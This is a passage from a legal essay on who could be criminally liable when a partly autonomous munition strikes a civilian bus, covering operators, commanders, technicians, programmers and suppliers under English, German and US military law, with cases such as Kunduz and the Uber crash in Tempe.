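The corporal who takes over the console after the launch is harder to convict on these grounds. The corporal did not create the danger and, unlike Fagan, has performed no act that could continue, so any duty to act has to come from the corporal's job.

English courts accept duties of that kind. The Court of Appeal cited the case of a lorry driver convicted over the deaths of 58 migrants in a sealed container. He had taken on responsibility for them and knew that nobody else could realistically keep them from suffocating. The court also cited the case of Adomako, an anaesthetist convicted of manslaughter after a patient's breathing tube came loose during an eye operation. He failed to notice for several minutes, although an expert testified that a competent anaesthetist would have recognised the problem within 15 seconds. Adomako had not disconnected the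 tube, but his job was to watch the patient and the equipment, much as the corporal's job is to watch the munition.

Under section 13 of the Federal Ministry of Justice's *German Criminal Code* (1998), people who fail to prevent a result are criminally liable only if they had a legal duty to prevent it and the omission is equivalent to causing it by a positive act. The court may reduce the sentence for an omission. Section 8 places the offence at the time when the person was required to act. For the corporal, that is the few seconds in which the corporal should have pressed the button, so it does not matter that the corporal was elsewhere at launch.

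The code does not list who is legally responsible, and German courts and scholars have worked that out case by case. The *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) names some sources of the duty, including the law, a contract and the creation of a risk. Creating a risk is a narrower ground in Germany than in England, because German courts generally require the earlier conduct to have breached a duty. A sergeant who launched after careful checks might not have breached one. But being assigned to control a dangerous machine is enough to create the duty, so both the sergeant at the console and the corporal who takes over have it.

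Section 13 also applies to war crimes in German courts, because the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Code of Crimes against International Law* (2002) adopts the general criminal law except where it provides otherwise. Germany therefore has the general rule on omissions that the Rome Statute lacks. However, section 13 is an imperfect fit for the basic German offence of directing an attack against civilians, because it refers to preventing a "result" and the offence requires none. A corporal who recognised the bus and let the passengers die would be easier to charge with murder or manslaughter than with that offence.

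### Killing through carelessness

Three offences could cover an operator who did not recognise the bus but should have.

In England, the prosecution in a gross negligence manslaughter case must prove that the accused owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the death, and that the breach was bad enough to be criminal. It must also prove that a reasonable person would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death.

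**Germany.** Under section 222 of the Criminal Code, anyone who negligently causes a death faces up to five years in prison or a fine. An honest mistake about the target rules out intent, but the person who made it can still be liable for negligence.

In the United States, negligent homicide is an offence under Article 134 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The accused's act or failure to act must have caused a death, the killing must have been unlawful, and the accused must have shown at least simple negligence, an ordinary lack of due care. The conduct must also have harmed good order and discipline or discredited the armed forces. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

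The difference between gross and simple negligence could decide a case in version B. On the time budget used earlier, an operator who notices the warning after the fifteenth second is too late, so even one who turns away to pour coffee could miss it. A court-martial might find that simple negligence, especially if regulations required a second person to take over the screen, but an English jury would be unlikely to call it gross. The jury would be more likely to do so if the operator had been watching a film for an hour.

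The prosecutor must then prove that an alert operator would have saved the bus. English courts apply this requirement strictly. *Causing death by failing to seek medical help* (2021) discusses the case of Ceon Broughton, who gave his girlfriend a drug at a music festival in 2017 and failed to get her medical help in time. An expert put her chance of survival with treatment at 90%. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* recounts that the expert would not say beyond reasonable doubt that she would have lived. The Court of Appeal quashed Broughton's manslaughter conviction. An abort command that works nine times in ten could leave the same doubt about whether using it would have saved the bus.

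In versions C and D, even an alert operator could not have stopped the munition, so a conviction would have to rest on some other chance to protect the bus.

A criminal defendant could also argue that nobody could have foreseen the software's error. Rethinking SLIC, a law blog, warns that a weapon's unpredictability could defeat a negligence claim in civil law. This argument should rarely help an operator whose job is to catch errors. The operator only needs to foresee that the software will sometimes mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, not why it will do so.

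### Neglect of duty

Military offences can avoid the problem of causation. Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, requires that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The offence does not require a death. The maximum prison sentence is three months for neglect and six months for wilful dereliction, rising to 18 months and two years respectively if the dereliction caused death or grievous bodily harm. British service law has a similar offence of performing a duty negligently.

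An operator who leaves the console in version D has therefore committed an offence, even though staying would not have saved anyone. The table shows how the offences would apply to an operator who had a duty to watch the console but stopped watching before the munition locked on, assuming that no lawful-combat defence succeeds.

| Offence | B: 30 seconds to stop | C: 5 seconds to stop | D: link jammed |
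|---|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence manslaughter (England) | Possible, if the lapse was gross and an abort would have worked | No, unless an earlier warning gave time to act | No, unless the operator could have protected the bus another way |
| Negligent killing (Germany) | Possible, for a less serious lapse too | As above | As above |
| Negligent homicide (US military) | Possible, on simple negligence | As above | As above |
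| Dereliction of duty (US military) | Yes | Yes, but probably without the higher penalty for causing death | Yes, but probably without the higher penalty for causing death |

Dereliction of duty is the easiest of these charges to prove, but a sentence of a few months barely reflects the gravity of killing a busload of civilians. The charge also depends on how the army defines the duty. If the unit's orders let one person supervise 20 munitions, an operator who was looking at another screen when the bus appeared probably did not neglect that duty.

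### Careless commanders in German law

The Rome Statute can make a negligent commander guilty of the same war crime as a subordinate who acted deliberately. Germany separates the two. Under section 4 of its Code of Crimes against International Law, a commander who knowingly fails to prevent a subordinate's crime receives the same punishment as the perpetrator. Section 14 creates a lesser offence for a commander who fails to supervise a subordinate properly. The prosecution has to prove that:

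- the commander, intentionally or negligently, did not supervise the subordinate properly;
- the subordinate committed a crime under the code;
- the commander could have discerned that the crime was imminent;
- the commander could have prevented it.

The maximum sentence is three years for a negligent breach and five for an intentional one. Failing to immediately report a subordinate's crime is a separate offence, also with a maximum of five years.

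If the corporal in version B boasts about earlier strikes on civilian cars and then deliberately lets the munition hit the bus, section 14 would cover a captain who heard the boasts and should have foreseen the strike. Like superior responsibility under the Rome Statute, it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime.

The ordinary offence of negligent killing has no such requirement, so a German prosecutor could use it against a captain who did not warn the next operator about an earlier mistaken strike. It also carries a higher maximum sentence than negligent supervision.

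### What the laws of war excuse

Lawful combatants have immunity from prosecution for acts of war that international law permits. Without it, any soldier who shot an enemy could be tried for murder. It is less clear how far this immunity protects careless soldiers, though Germany's best-known case suggests that the protection can be broad.

On September 4, 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered two American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz, Afghanistan. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank, and villagers had come to collect the fuel. Geneuss, in *Criminal Responsibility for the 2009 “Kunduz Airstrike”*, puts the dead at up to 142, most of them civilians. The European Court of Human Rights noted in *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) that nobody ever established the total. Klein had aerial video and an informant who said that only insurgents were present, but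 the informant was not at the scene and was relaying what others had told him. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd to scatter it, but Klein refused.

The federal prosecutor closed the case in April 2010. He concluded that Klein was not guilty of a war crime because Klein had believed that no civilians were there. He also ruled out every offence under the ordinary Criminal Code, because he considered the strike lawful under international law and treated that as a defence. Geneuss reports that the prosecutor also argued that Klein had no reason to check again or give a warning, since Klein was convinced that only insurgents were present.

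That argument comes close to treating an attacker's carelessness as an excuse for that same carelessness. The duty to verify a target exists to test what the attacker believes, and the test is most needed when the attacker is wrongly certain. Geneuss sets out the critics' alternative view that neglecting the precautions in Article 57 can make an attack unlawful, which removes the defence, and can also show the carelessness that negligent killing requires. A higher regional court and the Constitutional Court nevertheless upheld the prosecutor's decision.

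An operator who trusted the targeting software completely could raise Klein's defence. If it succeeded, over-trusting operators would escape liability under German negligence law, as they already do at the International Criminal Court. The defence is weaker for an operator who was not watching, because that operator had formed no belief about the vehicle.

A further obstacle in English law is *Mulcahy v Ministry of Defence* (1996), in which the Court of Appeal held that soldiers fighting an enemy owe one another no duty of care in civil law. Gross negligence manslaughter relies on the civil law duty of care, so a defence lawyer would try to extend that ruling to the passengers on the bus. This might not work. In the lorry driver's case, the migrants had joined in an illegal plan, which might have defeated a civil claim, but the judges refused to excuse him on that ground.

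### Who can prosecute, and who does

Soldiers usually remain subject to their own country's criminal law when abroad. American courts-martial can try American soldiers anywhere, and the German criminal code treats an omission as committed both where the person should have acted and where the result occurred. If a corporal at a console in Germany fails to stop a weapon from hitting a bus on another continent, any offence therefore counts as committed in Germany as well. The victims' own country may have less power to prosecute. Under the arrangements for foreign troops in Afghanistan, for example, only Germany could prosecute German soldiers for serious crimes there.

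This leaves the decision with the soldier's own state, which may have poor evidence and little desire to prosecute. German investigators reached the sandbank near Kunduz almost 11 hours after the bombing and found a few wrecked cars and no bodies. Klein himself took part in some of the early interviews. The European judges still found the investigation adequate. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021) explains that they held Germany had a duty to investigate but had not violated the human rights convention. Victims' families can use that duty to demand an investigation, but it doesn't entitle them to a prosecution.

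The United States has also been reluctant to prosecute. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the drone's crew and analysts mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Air Force's inspector general found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but only to someone looking for one. He found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

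### Drivers who supervised a car

Courts have more experience with people who failed to stop a partly automated car, although not much more.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had been looking down until about a second before the crash. Police concluded that she had been watching a television show on her phone, which her lawyers disputed.

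A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, which is more culpable than negligence, but not proof that the accused caused a death. Because of the plea, prosecutors did not have to prove that an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg, although the safety board thought such a driver probably could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

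In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing two people. A Tesla engineer testified that Aziz Riad had a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed that he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest in 2023 and received two years' probation.

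Both cases confirm that a supervisor can be criminally responsible for harm that software initiated, and that prosecutors will use the machine's own data as evidence. They settle little else because both ended in pleas, so no appeal court ruled on how much time a supervisor needs or how much trust in the software is reasonable.

The comparison also fails on the point that matters most for version C, which is whether the human could recognise the danger without the software. Vasquez had 5.6 seconds from the first detection, about the same as the operator's 5-second window, but anyone looking through the windscreen could see Herzberg in the road and know that the car must not hit her. The operator of a munition may have watched the bus for a minute without knowing that the software would select it. Braking for a pedestrian is also almost always right, whereas an operator who aborts every doubtful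 attack may leave enemy armour free to kill other soldiers. Drivers supervise only one car, cannot lose their brakes to enemy jamming, and have no combatant immunity.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence through the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. The car may issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over within a set period. The immunity ends when the person takes control or the period runs out. To be authorised, the car must give the person enough time to take over and be able to deal safely with a failure to do so. The government plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

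Vasquez and Aziz Riad would not have benefited from the immunity. A vehicle counts as driving itself under the Act only if nobody needs to monitor it with a view to immediate intervention, and both were supposed to be monitoring their vehicles for that purpose. The munition in version B would fall outside the immunity for the same reason.

The handover rule is still a useful model for weapons. Under a similar rule, the operator in version C would not be liable for failing to respond to a demand that left no time to do so, and the army could not field a munition that relied on such a demand. Copying the immunity as well would be a mistake. A user-in-charge who sees a hazard but has received no transition demand seems to commit no driving offence by doing nothing. An operator who sees the bus, however, already has a duty under Article 57 to call off the attack, whether or not the console has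 issued a demand.

### Prosecutions so far

There is no publicly known prosecution, in any country, for failing to stop an autonomous weapon.

The closest military case involved an attack that people carried out. In April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS radar plane was supposed to control the airspace but did not intervene. The Air Force court-martialled Captain Jim Wang, who led the plane's weapons controllers, for dereliction of duty, and the court acquitted him in 1995. Negligent homicide charges against one of the fighter pilots never reached trial. Since military prosecutors could not convict a supervisor over the deaths of people on their own side, they may hesitate to prosecute one over an attack on a foreign bus.

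Courts have convicted drone operators who had full control. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR) reports that in June 2025 a Ukrainian court found Stepan Suminin, a corporal in a Russian military intelligence brigade, guilty of using a quadcopter to attack two civilians in a village in the Kherson region. It was the first war-crime conviction of a Russian drone operator there. According to Daily News Hungary, a Russian military court sentenced the Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi in absentia to life in prison over explosives that Ukrainian forces had allegedly laid by remote control on a road in Russia's Kursk region. The charge was terrorism, which lets a state prosecute an enemy soldier without treating the attack as an act of war.

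The evidence in the Suminin case included messages in which, according to IWPR, Suminin confessed to the attack to his brother and his commander. These messages made it possible to prove that he had acted deliberately. An operator who merely fails to press a button is unlikely to send such messages, and the operator's own army would hold the console log that might show what the operator saw.

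## Choices made before launch

The law on omissions seems to reward an army for fielding weapons that nobody can stop:

1. An operator can be guilty of failing to stop an attack only if the operator was able to stop it.
2. Nobody can stop a munition that has no abort function, or one whose abort function somebody has disabled.
3. The operator of such a munition therefore cannot be guilty of failing to stop it, and the operator's commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent that crime.
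4. A soldier who launches the munition in good faith lacks the intent or knowledge that a war crime usually requires.
5. So an army can lower its members' risk of conviction by fitting no abort function, or by disabling the one it has.

In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo accepts the first step, which is partly why she wants a treaty that obliges states to keep human control.

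Nobody is known to have been prosecuted for failing to stop an autonomous weapon, so armies that leave out the abort function probably do so to resist jamming or to save money rather than to avoid criminal liability. Leaving it out would also protect only individuals, since on Gaeta's account the state is responsible for the strike on the bus in every version of the case. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that existing international law makes nobody criminally liable when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and proposes holding states accountable instead. If states had to pay compensation for each such strike, armies would have a reason to keep the abort function even if their operators would rather not have one.

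### The reply from prior fault

When nobody could have stopped a munition after launch, the usual approach is to look for blame in what people did earlier, which lawyers call prior fault. A driver who has fallen asleep cannot brake, but a court can convict him for driving on when he felt drowsy. Similarly, someone who chose to build, alter or launch a munition that nobody could stop may be to blame for the harm it causes, provided that they foresaw the danger to the degree the offence requires.

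The drowsy driver's earlier conduct is an offence in itself, because driving on was careless and killed someone. More controversially, some courts also use prior fault to replace an element of an offence that was missing when the harm occurred. *Prior-fault blame in England and Wales, Germany and the Netherlands* (Goldberg, Child and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Nadruku, a rugby league player in Australia who assaulted two women in a Canberra bar in 1997. The court acquitted him because he had been too drunk to form the necessary intent. An English court would have convicted him by letting his decision to get drunk replace the missing mental element.

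This kind of substitution is hard to extend to weapons. English courts use it almost only for intoxication. One exception covers people who foresee that they may lose control, such as a diabetic who takes insulin, does not eat properly and then drives. The Rome Statute has a similar rule for people who get drunk despite knowing that they are likely to commit a crime as a result, or who disregard that risk, but none for people who disable equipment.

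Countries also disagree about how much the person must have foreseen. For intentional crimes, German courts require a double intent, meaning that the accused meant to get drunk and also meant to commit the later offence, or at least accepted the risk of committing it. The Dutch Supreme Court required much less in 2008, when it held a man responsible for offences during a cannabis psychosis because he could have known that cannabis carries some risk, although his defence said he had never had such symptoms before. Under a rule like the Dutch one, a technician who disabled an abort function would be liable for almost anything the munition later hit. The German rule would require the technician to have accepted that it might hit civilians, which is a fairer test for a war crime.

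Even in Germany, some scholars object that no statute authorises this use of prior fault. The courts reply that someone who gets drunk in order to commit a crime has already begun to commit it. But in 1996 the Federal Court of Justice refused to apply that theory to drunk driving, because a person who is getting drunk has not yet begun to drive. By the same reasoning, someone who disconnects a weapon's radio receiver in a workshop has not yet begun to attack a bus.

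A prosecutor would usually do better to charge the earlier choice as an offence in its own right. This needs no special doctrine for negligent killing, since the earlier carelessness may already breach the duty of care, as Goldberg and colleagues note of German law. For a war crime, the earlier choice must amount to making the attack or helping someone else commit the crime, and the person must have had the required mental element when making that choice.

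An army that removed abort functions to protect its soldiers from blame might create evidence against itself. A memo recommending version E because nobody could then blame the operators would show that its author expected attacks that somebody ought to stop, but not that the author was virtually certain of one. It would therefore help a prosecutor more in a national court than at the International Criminal Court.

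Legislators could also create a separate offence. Germany punishes people who get senselessly drunk and then commit a wrongful act for which they cannot be blamed, and English academics have long favoured an intoxication offence that would more accurately describe what the offender did wrong. A comparable military offence could punish anyone who knowingly disabled a weapon's stop function if an unlawful strike followed. A court could then convict a technician of disabling the stop function rather than of attacking a bus.

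### The launcher, the technician and the commander

The people who make these earlier choices differ in how close they are to the strike and in what they are likely to foresee.

| Person | Earlier choice | Distance from the strike | What the person could plausibly foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | Launches although the link will be jammed | Minutes or hours | That nobody could correct a mistake on this road |
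| Technician | Disables the abort function | Hours or days, and somebody else launches | That a later abort command would fail |
| Commander | Picks version E when version B is available | Hours or days | How often the software errs and how much civilian traffic there is |
| Designer | Leaves out the abort function | Often years | That some user might one day need it |

A sergeant who launches the version B munition knowing that the enemy will jam its link has in effect launched version E. The sergeant's later inability to stop it is no defence to a charge based on the launch. On Gaeta's account the sergeant performs the attack, but the prosecutor still has to prove the mental element, and knowledge of the jamming doesn't prove that the sergeant knew about the bus.

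If the road is closed to civilians, the launch may be lawful. If buses use it and the sergeant knows that the software sometimes mistakes them for armoured vehicles, launching may be reckless. A court following the Galić judgment could punish that recklessness, but the International Criminal Court probably could not. The sergeant also knows about the jamming, and so can't claim to have relied on the operator to catch mistakes. The case against the sergeant is stronger still if the sergeant turned off a setting that would have ended the attack when the link failed.

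Suppose a technician disconnects the munition's abort receiver because operators keep calling off good attacks, and tells nobody. The next day an operator recognises that the target is a bus and presses the abort button 18 seconds after lock-on, early enough to save it, but the munition flies on. Causation is unusually easy to prove because the log shows a timely command that would have worked if the receiver had been connected.

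The mental element is harder to prove. The technician knew that an abort would fail, but not that a bus would come. A national court could convict for manslaughter or negligent killing if the risk was obvious enough. A war crime conviction is unlikely unless the technician acted to help somebody carry out a planned attack on civilians.

The result may change if the operator was asleep. The technician can argue that a working receiver would have made no difference because nobody would have pressed the button, and the operator can argue that pressing it would have made no difference because the receiver was disconnected. If the court asks separately whether the bus would have survived without each person's fault, both may escape a homicide conviction. To avoid that, the court would have to consider the two failures together. A charge of dereliction of duty avoids the problem because it does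 not depend on the deaths.

**The commander.** A captain has both versions in store and a reliable radio link, but chooses version E, which has no abort function. On the invented figures used earlier, a munition that searches the road for nine hours has a 42% chance of locking on to a civilian vehicle by mistake, and version E would then attack it. With an abort function, an operator who responds to 80% of warnings in time and then recognises 90% of civilian vehicles would stop 72% of the mistaken attacks, reducing the chance of a civilian strike to about 14%. Choosing version E therefore triples the risk. A captain who knew these figures and had no military reason for the choice would probably be reckless.

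Neither figure is close to virtual certainty, but the probability can be in a larger operation. If the captain sends ten version E munitions on separate nine-hour searches in the same conditions, the chance that at least one attacks a civilian vehicle is over 99%. A prosecutor could argue that the captain knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. The captain could answer that the attacks were aimed at armoured vehicles, and that expecting a mistake somewhere is not the same as making civilians the object of attack. The International Criminal Court might well accept that answer. With ten supervised munitions the chance would still be 78%, and it would rise with more launches, so a court that treated statistical near-certainty as intent could convict commanders who had used every available safeguard.

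Bo and colleagues report the view that commanders may be negligent if they know that an available software update would make a weapon more accurate but do not install it. By that standard, choosing version E without a good reason is negligent too. But the view concerns superior responsibility, so it applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

A written record of the choice would make such cases easier to judge. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which commanders decide beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do. Devitt models them on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves, and intends them especially for operations too fast or too slow for people to supervise properly. A captain who had recorded the bus traffic and launched anyway would have given the prosecutor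 good evidence of foresight. The directive could also help the defence if it showed that the captain had followed limits that experts had tested and senior officers had approved.

### Programmers and designers

Prosecutors may look first at the people closest to a strike, and designers are usually further from it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, safety investigators found failings by both the company and Vasquez, the supervising driver. The authorities ended their criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019 but later charged Vasquez.

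Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, argues that programmers deserve more attention. They control how a weapon recognises targets and reacts to changes around it, and Bo contends that this control continues into the attack. A court could in principle treat an unlawful attack as the result of a programmer's work if the programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and if preventing it was among the programmer's "functional obligations" (roughly, part of the job).

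The theory is limited to functional obligations, so it does not apply to everyone who worked on the weapon. If a badly designed recognition algorithm mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle, its programmer might be responsible. If a contractor had wrongly labelled buses in the training images, and the programmer could not have foreseen it, the contractor might be responsible instead.

It is less clear who must provide an abort function. Bo, writing about self-driving cars, suggests that the human-machine interface arguably falls outside a programmer's obligations. On that view, the interface designer might be responsible for a missing abort button, or the officials who ordered a munition without one. If the army specified version E, the army made the decisive choice. The designer's legal position is worse if the army asked for an abort function and the designer left it out to meet a deadline.

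Bo's treatment of jamming is harder to accept. She says that communication failures caused by jamming may lead to incidents that nobody could attribute to a programmer. Her better test for enemy interference, in the same discussion, is whether the programmer could have foreseen it and protected the weapon against it. A programmer can expect an enemy to jam radio links, and somebody has to decide what the munition will do when its link fails. A programmer who makes it continue the attack has made a choice about version D, even if only the enemy can cause the jamming.

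The prosecutor would also need a theory of causation. The simplest test is whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct, but so many people contribute to a weapon that this could include almost everyone. Another test, found in the American Model Penal Code, is whether the result was within the risk that the accused knew of or should have known of. The main danger in leaving out an abort function is that nobody can correct a targeting mistake, so the strike on the bus fits this second test well.

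Proving the mental element is harder. Bo argues that if recklessness is not enough under the Rome Statute, programmers will escape responsibility in most of the cases people expect. A designer who omits the abort function to make the munition cheaper may foresee that it will someday hit civilians, but will rarely be virtually certain that it will.

**The link to an armed conflict.** Gaeta concludes that, in principle, a programmer cannot be responsible for a war crime when the system fails. A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and programmers usually work in peacetime, with no particular conflict in view. This preliminary objection applies to the makers of any weapon, not only autonomous ones.

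The argument that an engineer's work lacks the necessary connection to the conflict is persuasive if the engineer designed version E years before the war. It is much weaker if, in the second year of the war, the engineer sends the army an update that removes the abort function so that the munition flies better under jamming. Bo points out that programmers may write or upgrade software during a conflict and may adjust a weapon's target settings before or during an operation. An engineer who did such work during the conflict would have the necessary connection to it, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element.

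**Individual duties in weapons review.** Gaeta suggests that a serious failure to determine whether a new weapon was illegal could be a crime if the Article 36 duty to review new weapons also bound the individuals who study, develop, acquire or adopt them. She presents this as a hypothesis that needs further work.

This would solve the problem of timing, because the duty exists in peacetime. It might cover an official who approved version E without any review. It would be less likely to cover an official who reviewed the munition carefully and approved it only for empty roads, or a designer who gave the reviewers accurate information. Since the law probably does not require every weapon to have an abort function, a reviewer could lawfully approve a weapon without one. And because Article 36 is addressed to states, making its breach a personal crime would require new law.

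Bo and colleagues think developers are better classed as accomplices than as perpetrators. The Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, even if they do so long beforehand and from far away. But there is no crime to assist if the soldiers honestly mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle.

If the soldiers deliberately let the munition hit the bus, the designer is liable for assisting them only if he also acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Commentators disagree about how much this requires beyond knowledge, but a designer who wanted only to sell munitions would probably not meet the requirement.

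National negligence law reaches further. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Gless, Silverman and Weigend argue that people who let a self-teaching robot interact with humans can foresee that it might get out of control, and that this may be enough for negligence. Because many robots are useful, they would limit operators' criminal liability to cases where the operators failed to take reasonable measures to control the risk. If courts applied that limit to designers too, leaving out an abort function could be negligent for a munition that searches busy roads for nine hours, but reasonable for one that searches an empty area for ten minutes.

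According to the Asser Institute's *In or out of control?*, Bo also worries that too much emphasis on prosecution could hold back technology that might reduce civilian casualties. She thinks civil, product, state or corporate liability will often be more suitable. That seems right when a flaw results from small decisions by dozens of engineers, none of whom knew enough to deserve a conviction.

### Switches held by suppliers

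A manufacturer or supplying state might keep the power to disable a weapon after delivering it, and some such powers are well documented. American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe have coded locks, and the United States controls the codes. In February 2023 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service for controlling drones.

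The "kill switch" that some Europeans feared in the American F-35 fighter in early 2025 was a rumour, and the Pentagon office that runs the programme denied that one existed. Foreign air forces depend on the United States for software, data and spare parts. Losing that support would make the aircraft less useful over time but would not stop them in flight.

A supplier is unlikely to save the bus, because nobody at the company will normally be watching the video during those 30 seconds. Its switch matters more when strikes on civilian vehicles continue for weeks. Holding the switch does not automatically create a duty to use it. Milch's judges similarly found that his power to stop the medical experiments did not make him responsible for them. A sales manager who can cancel the army's software licence has not taken on a role like the operator's, but a company engineer who monitors every flight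 under contract and can send an abort command has done so and could have a similar duty.

National law on dangerous products could create a wider duty. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill. With a remote switch, a munitions maker could recall its products in seconds. The comparison is imperfect, because a munition is supposed to be dangerous and the army may need it for lawful attacks. The two cases are most alike when the maker learns of a defect, such as software that mistakes buses for armoured vehicles, and neither warns the army nor disables the munitions.

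The Geneva Conventions require states to "ensure respect" for them. The ICRC reads this duty as covering violations by other states, but the United States rejects that reading. On the ICRC's view, a supplying state that could stop a customer's repeated attacks on buses and did nothing might violate international law, though that alone would not make any of its officials criminally liable.

A company director risks criminal liability more by continuing to help a customer than by leaving a kill switch unused. Suppose the customer's army deliberately sends munitions after buses, and the director knows this but keeps supplying the software updates they need. Supplying updates is assistance, so the prosecutor does not have to prove a duty to disable the munitions, which would be necessary if the director had only left them switched on. Knowledge could be enough under the Yugoslavia tribunal's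 approach, while the International Criminal Court would also consider the director's purpose.

The supplier therefore has an incentive similar to the army's, since giving up the switch removes one possible ground for blame. The American memorandum of June 2026 gives suppliers of military AI another reason to give up the switch, because it is meant to prevent companies from disabling systems that the government uses.

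Cutting off a commercial satellite service can also be dangerous if it carries abort commands. If the company does so during a mission, the commands can no longer reach the munition in the air, and version B becomes version D. An executive who knew the cutoff would have this effect would be in much the same position as the technician who disconnected the receiver.

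## Blaming an operator who had no real control

If a munition hits a bus, investigators will know within hours who was at the console, but they may need months to find out that a technician had disconnected the abort receiver or that a supplier had cut the link that carried the commands. Until then, it may seem that the operator could have stopped the attack with the abort button but didn't.

### The moral crumple zone

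Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times was blaming "human error" on its front page. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information,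 and managers had ignored a clogging problem for weeks.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the stall warning stopped because the computer classed the readings as invalid. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

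Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover still fails, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned. An army that specified a five-second abort window would put the operator in version C in the same position.

The Uber crash in Tempe, described earlier, fits this pattern less well because Vasquez had more control than the operator in version C. Uber's software was driving a Volvo whose own safety features were off, and within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board later named a failure by Vasquez as the main cause, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* reports that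 the board also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers. The complaint in her case is that she alone faced charges, not that she was blameless.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered nothing. The accidents came to light slowly, and by the time they did, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised accident.

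Her cases, mostly American, show how the press and public assign blame, but she does not examine legal liability. If Hawley is right, the military has made a similar mistake at least once, when a board wanted to reprimand a Patriot officer for not aborting a missile in flight. Militaries have also erred by punishing nobody, as after the Tornado shootdown and the Kabul drone strike.

Of the two nominal controls, version C puts the operator at greater risk of blame. Its log would show a working link, a warning and no abort command, which looks like negligence until someone works out that the operator had too little time to abort. In version D, an operator who presses the dead button leaves a record of trying, provided the console logs the attempt. If the operator sees that the link is dead and doesn't press the button, the log could look as bad as version C's.

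### The responsibility gap

Excusing the operator can leave nobody to answer for the deaths. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerns machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour through contact with its surroundings, so it will make some mistakes that its makers and users could not predict.
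3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for those mistakes.

In Gaeta's summary of the dilemma, societies can either use such machines and accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm, or give up the machines and their benefits.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made a related argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Nobody can fight a war justly unless somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
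2. Programmers cannot fairly answer for the weapon's choice of target if they warned the army that it might choose wrongly.
3. The commander cannot either, because the order to use the weapon does not determine which target it chooses.
4. The weapon cannot, because punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Both arguments are weaker for the munition than for the machines Matthias and Sparrow had in mind, because the munition apparently does not learn and barely makes choices. A commander can also know the error rate well without being able to predict a particular mistake. A commander who knows that the software misidentifies one civilian vehicle in a hundred cannot foresee that it will misidentify this bus, but can fairly be held responsible for sending the munition over a busy road, just as an artillery officer is responsible for using an inaccurate gun near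 a village.

Blame can also fall on whoever made an earlier choice, such as setting a five-second window or launching despite known jamming, instead of on the operator. In that case there is no responsibility gap.

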